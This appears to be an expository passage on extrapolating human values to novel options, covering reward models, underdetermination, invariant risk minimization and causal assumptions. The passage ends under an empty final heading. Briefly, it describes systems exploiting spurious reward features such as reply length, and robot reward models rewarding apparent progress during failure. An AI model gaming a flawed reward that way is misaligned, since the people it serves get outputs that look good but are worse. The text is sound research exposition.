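# Structural assumptions for extrapolating human values to novel options

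## Why judged options do not settle the value of unjudged ones

Extrapolating human values means using the judgments people have already made to work out how they would value options that nobody has judged. An option is anything that someone could choose or bring about and that a person could value, from a reply in a chat to a future society. Economists face a version of this problem when they forecast demand for a product that does not exist yet, and moral philosophers face it when they apply a principle to populations far larger than any real one. The problem matters in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on human judgments, and a very capable system could bring about many things that those judgments did not cover.

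The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He would much rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never met one there, so nothing he has done shows it. Such gaps matter more as the system that has to fill them becomes more powerful. A program that picks the next song needs to know its user's taste in music. A system more capable than people would need to know what they think of catastrophes without precedent. (De Font-Reaulx himself is hopeful, because he thinks that people's values hang together rationally in a way that makes many of them predictable.)

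A value model is a function, learned or written down, that assigns each option the value people would give it. The support of the data is the region of options that the human judgments came from, and novel options lie outside it. To rank novel options, a value model needs a structural assumption, which is a claim about the form of human values that holds both inside and outside the support, and so connects the judgments to the novel options.

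### How comparisons become scores

The most widely used value models are reward models, which developers train on human comparisons and then use to train an AI system. Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe the general approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Most real tasks, unlike games, have no score, so users give feedback on what the system does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the system learns by trial and error to earn high predicted scores. This approach assumes that machine learning can capture what users intend accurately enough. Leike and colleagues knew that the methods of the time performed poorly outside their training data, but did not think this contradicted the assumption. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that reward models have remained central to the later stages of training language models, and warns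 that a reward model's high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour from the system trained with it.

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. A rater who could not choose between a mark of 7.3 and one of 8.1 can often still pick the better of two replies. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry rule. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that a rater prefers *y* to another reply *y′* is then

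P(*y* over *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

A reply has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and a 95% chance if it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected one).

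Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. That ambiguity is harmless, but a worse one affects pairs that nobody compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if real preferences have the Bradley-Terry form, ideal training recovers the right probabilities for essentially all pairs that occur in the data. The guarantee does not cover other pairs, though the probabilities for some of them can still be inferred, since comparisons of A with B and of B with C put A and C on one scale. But if no comparison links two groups of replies, raising every score in one group by any amount fits the data equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same limit for language models, where scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training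 comparisons connect.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on real data, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on one of the four, UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets scored 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on SHP, whose comparisons best covered the differences that mattered in the test, scored 78.4%. The correct answers in the test came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with human judgments.

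*Position* (2026) describes how three leading reward models for robots scored videos of real failures. All three gave rising rewards throughout, even while the robot was failing. The paper attributes this to the models having learned to reward signs of progress, which accompanied success in their training data.

### Two value functions, one set of judgments

Better training cannot remove the difficulty. Suppose people have judged lives of every length up to 100 years, and have always valued a life at one point per year. At least two value functions fit all these judgments perfectly. One, Count, gives a point for every year, however many there are. Another, Cap, gives a point for every year up to 100 and nothing after that.

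If the value of several lives is the sum of their values, Count and Cap disagree about whether one life of 1,000 years is better than five lives of 80. Both give the five lives a total of 400 points, but Count gives the long life 1,000 and Cap gives it 100, so only Count ranks the long life higher. More judgments of lives up to 100 years would not settle the disagreement, because Count and Cap predict every one of them equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer.

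If we take any value model that fits the data and add a function that is zero everywhere on the support, the sum fits the data exactly as well. Off the support, the sum can take any value. For example, Cap is Count plus a function that is zero up to 100 years and then falls by one point a year, reaching −900 at a life of 1,000 years.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) contains a theorem to this effect. If the unknown function is only required to be continuous, then for any prediction rule there is a model that matches the data exactly and makes the rule's error off the support arbitrarily large. The paper also gives a condition under which the values on the support determine all the others. The condition is that the permitted functions form a family closed under addition and scaling, in which any function that is zero on the support is zero everywhere. Straight lines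 meet this condition, since a line that is zero from 0 to 100 is zero everywhere. Anyone who allows only straight lines is left with Count, but the restriction to straight lines is what eliminates Cap, since the judgments have not changed.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that ambiguity between reward functions is harmless where they all lead to the same outcomes. For example, a hospital that allocates treatment among patients none of whom will live past 100 can use either Count or Cap, but the choice begins to matter once somebody can offer a life of 1,000 years.

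### Behaviour does not separate values from planning

So far we have assumed that the values on the support are known. That is generous, because what people do depends on their beliefs and mistakes as well as on what they want. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this familiar worry into a formal result. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing more by watching her. The observer has to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. A split is compatible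 with the policy if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly that policy.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy, so every reward function belongs to some compatible split.

One would like to rule such splits out as contrived, and the usual tool is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then describe three absurd splits that do well on this measure:

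- The person wants nothing at all, and follows her policy by rote.
- The person wants only to do, at each moment, whatever her policy prescribes, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid doing what her policy prescribes, and fails every time.

Any compatible split yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no split can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd split needs only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are all close to the minimum complexity. The correct split also has a negated version, in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and plans so perversely that she gets what she really wants anyway. Negating the correct split takes only two sign changes, so the negated version is about as simple.

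Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct split is more complex than the absurd ones. They note that a correct split would have to record the exact size of every bias, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple recipe. These grounds are weak, because human behaviour is itself complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might well include something like real wants and real planning. Few people would accept a similar argument against looking for simple laws of physics. A stronger objection is that even if the correct split is the simplest of all, its opposite is only a few characters longer. Simplicity would then only slightly favour a person's actual goals over their exact reversal.

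Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want Bob's money and think, from her cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he is ahead. The two aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. An onlooker could try to tell which aim she has by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting what she does then already requires assumptions about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and lapses, so they must share many of these assumptions.

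Comparison data have a similar weakness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices between two options cannot by themselves separate what raters value from how much attention they paid and what they pick by default. A larger model, a prior over rewards or more data of the same kind does not resolve this ambiguity.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows how much an assumption about human behaviour can limit errors in the inferred reward. With no restriction on how the real person behaves, a slightly wrong model of their behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. For any dataset with continuous actions, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They then add a technical condition, log-concavity,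 which roughly means that as the reward for chocolate rises, someone who already prefers it to vanilla never switches back. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. They acknowledge that the condition fails in at least one simple navigation task, and they assume throughout that the data single out one best reward.

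### Three kinds of novelty and four assumptions

Options can be novel in different ways. Some combine known features in a new way. For example, people may have judged long lives and solitary lives, but never a long solitary one. Others have a more extreme amount of a known feature, such as a life of 1,000 years. Others have a new feature, such as the ability to pass one's memories to another person.

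Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that statisticians use to extrapolate beyond their data into three kinds: fixed formulas, such as a straight line; constraints on a function's shape, such as smoothness or additivity; and knowledge of a mechanism, often a causal one. For human values, the candidate assumptions worth examining are invariance, causal mechanism, compositionality and smoothness.

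Invariance means that the relation between certain features and value stays the same in every environment, meaning every setting in which data are collected, such as a population, a period or a task. It is mainly used to guard against spurious features, which correlate with value in the data but do not affect it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a flawed reward as *r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*, where *q* is how acceptable an output really is, *s* is a spurious feature, and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the reward tracks *q*. If raters happened to like replies that were also long, *s* could be length, and a system that maximises *r* would tend to produce long replies that are no better. Data from several environments can show that length is an unreliable guide to value, so invariance helps with new combinations of features, such as a reply that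 is long and useless. On its own, it does not support extrapolation to more extreme amounts of a feature, because a relation can be the same in every environment and still be unknown beyond the observed range. It also helps with new features only if they do not affect value.

Assuming a causal mechanism means assuming that certain features produce the judgment through a process that keeps working when other things change. A feature is causal if changing it alone would alter the judgment. This assumption also handles new combinations, and it is the most plausible of the four for new features, provided that the new thing matters through something people already care about, as the scorpion matters through its effect on health. Extrapolating to extreme amounts requires knowing the mechanism's form. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example that a gravitational constant measured in a laboratory is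 good enough for calculating the energy of a rocket launch. They contrast this with a drug trial in adults, which is a poor guide to the drug's effects in infants when nobody fully understands how the drug works.

Under compositionality, the value of a whole depends only on the values of its parts and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is additivity, which sums the values of the parts. Additivity can extend known values to new combinations of familiar parts and to larger numbers of one part. The life-years example used it to add up the five lives. If each year is also a part, always worth one point, additivity yields Count. Cap is incompatible with valuing every life as the sum of its years at that rate. Additivity cannot supply a value for a part that nobody has valued.

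Smoothness means that a small change in an option changes its value by a limited amount. It is the natural assumption for more extreme amounts of a familiar feature, but it constrains value less as options get further from those already judged. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* limits how steep the unknown function can be and guarantees a bound on error that grows with the square of the distance from the support. For a new feature, smoothness helps only once someone can say how large a change the feature represents.

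### Licence, identification and partial identification

An assumption justifies an extrapolation if the conclusion follows from the assumption and the data, and if there is good reason to believe the assumption. Some assumptions meet only one of these conditions. Assuming that a life's value is a linear function of its length would determine the value of a 1,000-year life, but nobody has offered a reason to believe this assumption. The assumption that very long lives have some value or other is easy to believe, but it doesn't determine what that value is.

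A value is identified when the data and the assumption together leave only one possible answer, and partially identified when they leave a range. Economists have studied such ranges systematically since Charles Manski's work in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how they find the range that the data alone permit, then add assumptions one at a time and report how far each narrows it. Weaker assumptions give wider ranges that more people can believe. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a standard example, the average effect of a treatment on outcomes that lie between 0 and 1. Before any data are collected, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. Data on each person's treatment and outcome reduce the width of that range from 2 to 1. Narrowing it more requires further assumptions, so the range from the data alone often still includes zero.

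A range of possible values can be enough to settle a choice. Suppose that each year after the hundredth adds between zero and one point. A life of 1,000 years is then worth between 100 and 1,000 points, which doesn't settle whether it is better than five lives of 80 years, worth 400. A life of 300 years is worth between 100 and 300, so the five lives are better whichever value in the range is correct. Someone who thinks that a life can go on too long may object to the lower limit. But even if each extra year could subtract as much as a point, the range for 300 years would run from −100 to 300, and the five lives would still be better. The result does depend on the upper limit. If years after the hundredth could be worth more than one and a half points each, perhaps because wisdom accumulates, the 300-year life could be better, and tests on lives of up to 100 years could not rule that out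 by themselves.

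## Invariance in the coloured-digit experiment

An image classifier trained mostly on cows in pastures and camels in deserts can score well by relying on the colour of the ground, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to avoid this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, whereas a cow's shape is an equally good clue in both. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which removes this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the data from each environment (here, each country) separate and looked for a predictor that uses only relations that are the same in every environment.

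The same comparison could show that reply length is a spurious feature in a value model, if two groups of raters preferred long replies to short ones by different margins.

### The experiment and its results

To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task in which they knew which clue was spurious. They started from MNIST, a public collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and labelled each image 0 if its digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with 25% probability, so that even someone who read every digit perfectly would match only 75% of the labels.

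Next they coloured the images. In training, most images with the label 1 were red and most with the label 0 were green. This pattern failed for 20% of images in one training environment (A below) and 10% in the other (B). In the test environment it failed for 90%, so red usually meant 0.

| Environment | Digit matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Training A | 75% | 80% |
| Training B | 75% | 90% |
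| Test | 75% | 10% |

Colour was therefore the better clue throughout training and a disastrous one at test. These were the average accuracies over ten runs, with two theoretical benchmarks for comparison:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
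| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test, so the ordinary network was relying mainly on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's in training and about 50 points higher at test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, although nothing in IRM's training specified that colour should be ignored.

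### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. Write *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) for the predictor's average error in environment *e*. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these errors. IRM minimises the same sum under a constraint:

minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*, such that *w* is a best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

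For the usual measures of error, the constraint requires images with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. Colour fails this test because about 80% of red images have the label 1 in environment A and about 90% in environment B, so no single prediction for red images is best in both. The digit passes because 75% of high digits have the label 1 in both environments.

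Solving this exactly is hard, because every change to Φ means finding the best classifier again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that grows as *w* gets further from the best classifier. They measured this by how far *w* is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier in each environment. They did not use the distance between *w* and the best classifier itself because, in a simple example, that distance jumps at the desired solution and shrinks towards zero as the representation relies more heavily on the spurious feature.

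That left some redundancy, since any change to *w* can be undone by an opposite change to Φ. They removed it by fixing *w* at the number 1, so that Φ does all the work and *w* serves only as a probe. The practical version, which they called IRMv1, is

minimise Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · (gradient of *R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ) with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)² ].

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

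*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version of the task in which the penalty is easy to work out by hand. The digit group, the colour and the label are each +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. A predictor that outputs *c* for red and −*c* for green has the gradient *c*(*c* − 0.6) in environment A and *c*(*c* − 0.8) in environment B, so only *c* = 0 makes both zero. A predictor that outputs *c* for high digits and −*c* for low ones has the gradient *c*(*c* − 0.5) in both environments, which is zero at *c* = 0.5. Always predicting zero also has no penalty, but its error is larger, so IRM selects the digit predictor.

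### Why the success did not carry over

The 66.9% figure is somewhat inflated by how IRM's settings were chosen. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original experiment tried random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. This requires test data, which nobody has for a truly unknown environment, and there is no principled way to choose λ without it. When they reran the original task with random settings, IRM still beat ordinary training at test by a wide margin, but the network that best met IRM's objective in training did worse at test than one that always outputs zero.

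Others had trouble too. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, published on GitHub, reports that training was unstable and that reaching a test accuracy above 60% required trying many settings. When the penalty was too heavy, the network returned the same output for every image and never recovered. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) reports that IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 23% with the usual way of applying the penalty, varying by about 16 points between runs, and 66% with a more careful optimisation method.

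Kamath and colleagues found a flaw in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, that better optimisation would not fix. They reduced the label noise to 10% and had the colour mismatch the label in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit predicted the label better than the colour did in both. At test, the colour again mismatched the label in 90% of cases. Even with unlimited data, IRMv1 with a very large λ depends on colour more than ordinary training does. Its squared error at test is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.18 for IRM with its full constraint and 0.50 for always predicting zero.

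The penalty checks only one total per environment. The faulty predictor is slightly too confident when digit and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and in each environment these errors cancel exactly. The full constraint would rule this predictor out, because it applies to each prediction separately. Adding any number of environments does not help if the colour mismatches the label less than 28% of the time in each, because the same predictor still wins. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, whereas the theory had predicted it would do worse.

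Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found problems with the full version too. They assume unlimited data and hidden features, some with a fixed relation to the label and others whose relation to it varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM with a linear representation works only when there are more training environments than varying features. With as many or fewer environments, its best solution uses varying features and has a lower training error than the correct solution.

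To see why, suppose that raters come from two countries and that replies differ in length and flattery, neither of which affects their value. Length and flattery each predict approval to a different degree in each country, but one can usually combine them in proportions that predict it equally well in both. The combination then passes as invariant, though data from a third country would show that it isn't. The coloured digits had only one spurious feature, so two environments were enough to avoid this problem. Replies to a chatbot may differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways, and a developer would need more distinct groups of raters than there are irrelevant features.

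When the data are a nonlinear function of the hidden features, the number of training environments matters less than how close they are to the new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features near the training data and uses them everywhere else, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. Almost all the training data lie in the region where it ignores these features, so its penalty is tiny when there are many of them. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as the ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input. If the spurious relations have reversed there, as in the coloured digits, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

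This is the same problem as with Count and Cap. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't prove that training will find it, and networks may be biased towards simpler rules. Still, the IRM objective doesn't rule such a predictor out. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all possible environments, ordinary training would do just as well.

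Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of their paper. The students agree that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of the training environments. One remedy they mention is to assume the classifier has a simple form, such as a straight line. In a linear example elsewhere in the paper, with training noise levels of 10 and 20, IRM finds a predictor that works at every noise level. However, the predictor extrapolates beyond the data because it is linear, and invariance only determines which features it uses.

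Several groups have tried to repair the method. In 2020, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* recast it as a game between the environments and reported similar or better accuracy with much less variation. IRM fixes the average label among cases with the same prediction, while Huh and Baidya's version fixes the average prediction among cases with the same label, a constraint that holds up better when simplified. On the original coloured digits, their version reached 65% at test, about the same as well-optimised IRMv1, but its errors were smaller on a variant with less label noise. Their version assumes that each label is equally common in every environment. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that both methods need environments that overlap substantially, and neither clearly beat ordinary training on two collections of natural photographs.

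Kamath and colleagues cite a broader comparison in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who introduced IRM, found that ordinary training with modern networks and augmented data did as well as any method for handling new environments. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the idea of invariance to unlabelled data. The results so far suggest that invariance can remove a spurious feature when there are few such features, the environments overlap and the feature's reliability visibly varies across them, but they give little reason to trust a predictor far from its training data.

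### What counts as an environment for human values

In the digit experiment, the designers chose the environments and knew what they had in common. With human judgments, someone has to decide how to divide the data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments because they do not differ, and that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create false correlations or destroy the relation one is looking for. They also require that the expected label, given the label's direct causes, stay the same across environments, though almost anything else may change. For values, this means people in different environments must give the same judgment, on average, when the features that matter to them are the same.

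Framings, which are different descriptions of the same option, come closest to meeting this condition. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it. Most people who see both versions agree that the wording should not matter. A developer can therefore treat each wording as an environment and discard whatever depends on the wording, much as some developers now build reward models that penalise spurious features such as length.

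*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to three dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, one can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, one has to push somebody off a bridge into its path. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch and least acceptable in Footbridge. On average across countries, 81% of people accepted it in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

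The levels varied considerably between countries. People were less willing to accept a sacrifice where relational mobility was low, meaning it was hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that rejecting sacrifice signals that one is a trustworthy partner, and that this signal matters more where partners are harder to replace. They attribute the common ordering to basic cognitive processes rather than to culture.

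These judgments are not invariant by the definition behind IRM. The same dilemma gets a different average answer in different countries, so no predictor based only on the dilemma satisfies the constraint. Even a constant prediction fails, because overall approval differs between countries. Huh and Baidya's version does not apply either, since it requires approval to be equally common everywhere. The ordering does hold everywhere, but this is a weaker kind of invariance that allows the size of the gaps to vary.

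The ordering suggests that people in a forty-third country would probably also find Switch more acceptable than Footbridge. This prediction needs some caution, because the participants were visitors to a website and did not represent their countries. The countries are different environments, but the options in them are the same, so we can't predict from the ordering how people anywhere would judge a fourth dilemma unless we also know which features produced the first three judgments.

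IRM also raises an ethical problem. Suppose raters in one country value deference to elders and raters in another do not. IRM would treat deference like colour and discard it. That might be right if people in the first country approved of deference only because it tends to go with kindness. But if they value deference itself, IRM discards one of their values because people elsewhere don't share it. The ratings could be the same in both cases. Requiring invariance across cultures therefore keeps only what all of them value to the same degree, and that choice needs an ethical defence.

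The opposite mistake is also possible. If colour had matched the label 80% of the time in both training environments, IRM would have kept using it to predict the label. Similarly, a bias that people everywhere share will pass every test of invariance. Some moral philosophers think the reluctance to push someone off a footbridge to save five others is such a bias, a reaction to physical contact that has little to do with right and wrong. Others think it reflects a real moral difference between using a person and harming one as a side effect. Both views are compatible with the reluctance being universal.

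Historical periods raise the same questions, with the added complication that people often regard changes in their values as improvements. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) mentions users' changing preferences as an ordinary case in which the training data no longer match the conditions of use. A company that recommends products can simply follow the change. But if we treat the judgments of 1800 and of today as two environments with equal standing, any concern that has grown since 1800 will look unstable, including opposition to slavery. To exclude 1800 as mistaken, we need a view about which changes were progress, and we can't get that view from the data.

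Whether it is a good idea to ignore the varying features also depends on how broad a range of environments we consider possible. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which a predictor based on invariant features has the lowest worst-case error. Roughly, every environment must have a modified version, also possible, in which the other features add no information. They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and take the same picture against a blank background, where only the dog's appearance is informative.

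If every photograph that will ever matter shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is always useful, so ignoring it is a mistake. If the possible environments include total darkness, even the animal's appearance is unreliable, and no sensible solution exists. For values, the equivalent of darkness might be a society so different that its members share none of our reasons for approving of anything.

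Kamath and colleagues show that inferring invariance across all environments from a few requires strong assumptions. They describe a family of environments, indexed by the numbers from 0 to 1, in which studying every environment below ¼ does not reveal which predictors stay invariant in the rest. In simple cases, two environments are almost always enough to identify the invariant predictors if the probabilities vary analytically, meaning roughly that their behaviour on any interval determines their behaviour everywhere. Nobody has given a reason to think that cultures or historical periods vary this way, and studying finitely many of them cannot verify invariance across all possible ones.

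Finally, the main problem for value models may be replies that nobody has judged, rather than shifting correlations. In the dialogue that ends the original paper, a student argues that when people produce the labels by looking at the inputs, the relation between input and label is usually stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. The coloured digits were different because the designers chose the colours to fit the labels. Raters, however, see the whole reply, including its length, before they judge it. If they would judge the same reply in the same way wherever it came from, a model with enough data does not need to use length as a stand-in for their judgement. The difficulty is then with unjudged replies, and splitting the judged ones into environments adds no new judgements.

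### When there is only one environment

IRM works by comparing environments, so with only one, its objective reduces to ordinary training. It also can't tell two clues apart when they are perfectly correlated in the training data. Suppose a classifier has to tell lions from huskies, and every lion in its data is in a desert and every husky is in snow. Sorting by animal and sorting by background give the same answer on every training image, so the two rules can't be distinguished however the images are divided into environments.

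Stuart Armstrong, who proved the result about Occam's razor with Mindermann, calls his response to such cases concept extrapolation. He developed it in a series of posts in 2022 with colleagues at Aligned AI, a company he co-founded. He proposes that a system should recognise when a concept it has learned could extend to new situations in more than one way, work out the alternatives, and ask a person or act cautiously instead of simply adopting one of them. Armstrong regards this as central to making AI systems safe because smiles and other familiar signs of happiness, for example, are also likely to become unreliable in situations that a powerful system could create.

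*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turned a similar idea into a training method, DivDis. It needs labelled images from the original setting and unlabelled images from the new one, such as photographs that include lions in snow and huskies in deserts. A single network has several output heads, each making its own predictions. Training pushes every head to fit the labelled images and pushes the heads to be statistically independent on the unlabelled ones, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. A further term keeps the proportions of lions and huskies that each head predicts close to those in the labelled data, which stops a head from achieving independence by always giving the same answer.

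A person then chooses a head. She can label a few of the new images on which the heads' predictions differ most, or inspect which parts of an image each head relies on. One label may be enough to choose between two heads, since if she labels a lion in snow as a lion, she can rule out the head that sorts by background.

The demand for independence does more than it might seem to. Strictly speaking, four rules fit the original images, because each of the two unseen combinations could have either label:

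| Rule | Lion in snow | Husky in desert |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by animal | lion | husky |
| Sort by background | husky | lion |
| "Lion" if either clue points to a lion | lion | lion |
| "Lion" only if both clues do | husky | husky |

If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new images, sorting by animal and sorting by background are the only pair of these rules that are independent. DivDis with two heads will therefore tend to find the two rules that use one clue each, which is the desired result for lions and huskies.

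Demanding independence is less clearly right for values. Suppose people have judged only long lives full of company, which they liked, and short, solitary lives, which they did not. They may value length, or company, or they may think a long life is good only if it has company. A method that looks for independent rules could miss the last possibility. More heads might recover it, but only if the demand for independence were weak enough to allow overlapping rules.

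DivDis also assumes that someone can supply examples of the new setting. This is easy for photographs, but people can only describe options that nobody has yet brought about, and their descriptions may omit the features that matter.

Both methods rely on a person's judgement at the end. Someone who sees a lion in snow knows what it is because she already has the concept that the classifier lacked. But if she is asked whether a solitary life of 1,000 years would be good, she may have no answer ready and have to extrapolate from the lives she knows. Her conclusion may then depend on how the question describes the life.

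## Causal features in reward models

IRM compares environments to identify the features that matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, start instead from the process that produces a judgment, and ask what data would be enough to predict judgments that nobody has given. They borrow a framework from medical statistics. A prompt with two replies is the treatment, and the rater's choice between the replies is the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every pair she could be shown, but the data contain her choices only for the pairs she saw. Predicting her choice for an unseen pair is therefore like predicting how a patient would have responded to a drug she never took.

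### Five assumptions

Write *L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*) for a rater's potential choice between replies *y* and *y′* to prompt *x*. It is 1 if she would prefer *y* and 0 if she would prefer *y′*. Causal inference usually relies on three assumptions to connect potential choices to recorded ones:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice for a pair is the rater's potential choice for that pair. This could fail if her verdict depended on which pairs she had rated just before.
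- **Unconfoundedness.** Which prompts and replies a rater sees is unrelated to how she would judge them.
- **Positivity.** Every prompt has some chance of appearing in the data with every pair of replies.

Together they imply that

E[*L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*)] = E[*L* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*, *Y′* = *y′*].

The left side is the share of all raters who would prefer *y*. The right side is the share who did prefer it among those who saw the pair, which one can count. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that share determines the difference between the two replies' scores.

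Unconfoundedness often fails because many datasets come from users who write a prompt and then rate the answers to it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, doctors ask about obscure conditions, receive replies full of jargon, and like them. Other people rarely ask such questions and might dislike the same replies, but in the pooled data it would look as if everyone likes jargon on these topics. A developer who knows which users are doctors can analyse the two groups separately, but positivity must then hold within each group.

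Positivity is hopeless for text. A dataset contains a minute fraction of possible replies, and often only one person has rated each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about the features behind the text:

- **Latent sufficiency.** A limited set of features of the prompt and the reply determines the reward. Two replies to a prompt that share all these features get the same reward, however differently they are worded.
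- **Latent overlap.** Every combination of these features, across the prompt and both replies, has some chance of appearing in the data. (They call this latent positivity.)

Let *Z* stand for the features of a prompt and two replies, and *z* for their values in a case that nobody has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that consistency, unconfoundedness, latent sufficiency and latent overlap together imply

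E[*L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*)] = E[*L* | *Z* = *z*].

The proof starts from latent sufficiency, which means that people would judge the new pair as they would any other pair with the same features. Latent overlap means that such pairs occur in the data. Unconfoundedness means that the raters who saw them are not unusual in how they judge them, and consistency means that the data record what those raters really thought. So if people have compared terse, accurate answers to medical questions with long, vague ones, we can predict how they would judge a new pair of that kind even if no one has read it.

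Prompt features have to be in *Z* because they can change what makes a reply good. People want a summary to be shorter than a story, so no single length is ideal for both. If a prompt only added the same amount to the score of every reply to it, its features would cancel out of any comparison between those replies, and we could ignore them.

Latent overlap is a much weaker assumption than positivity, but it is still hard to satisfy. With only 20 yes-or-no features per reply, a pair of replies has about a trillion possible combinations of features. No dataset contains them all, so in practice a reward model also needs an assumption about how features combine, which the proposition does not provide.

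### What correlated features do to accuracy

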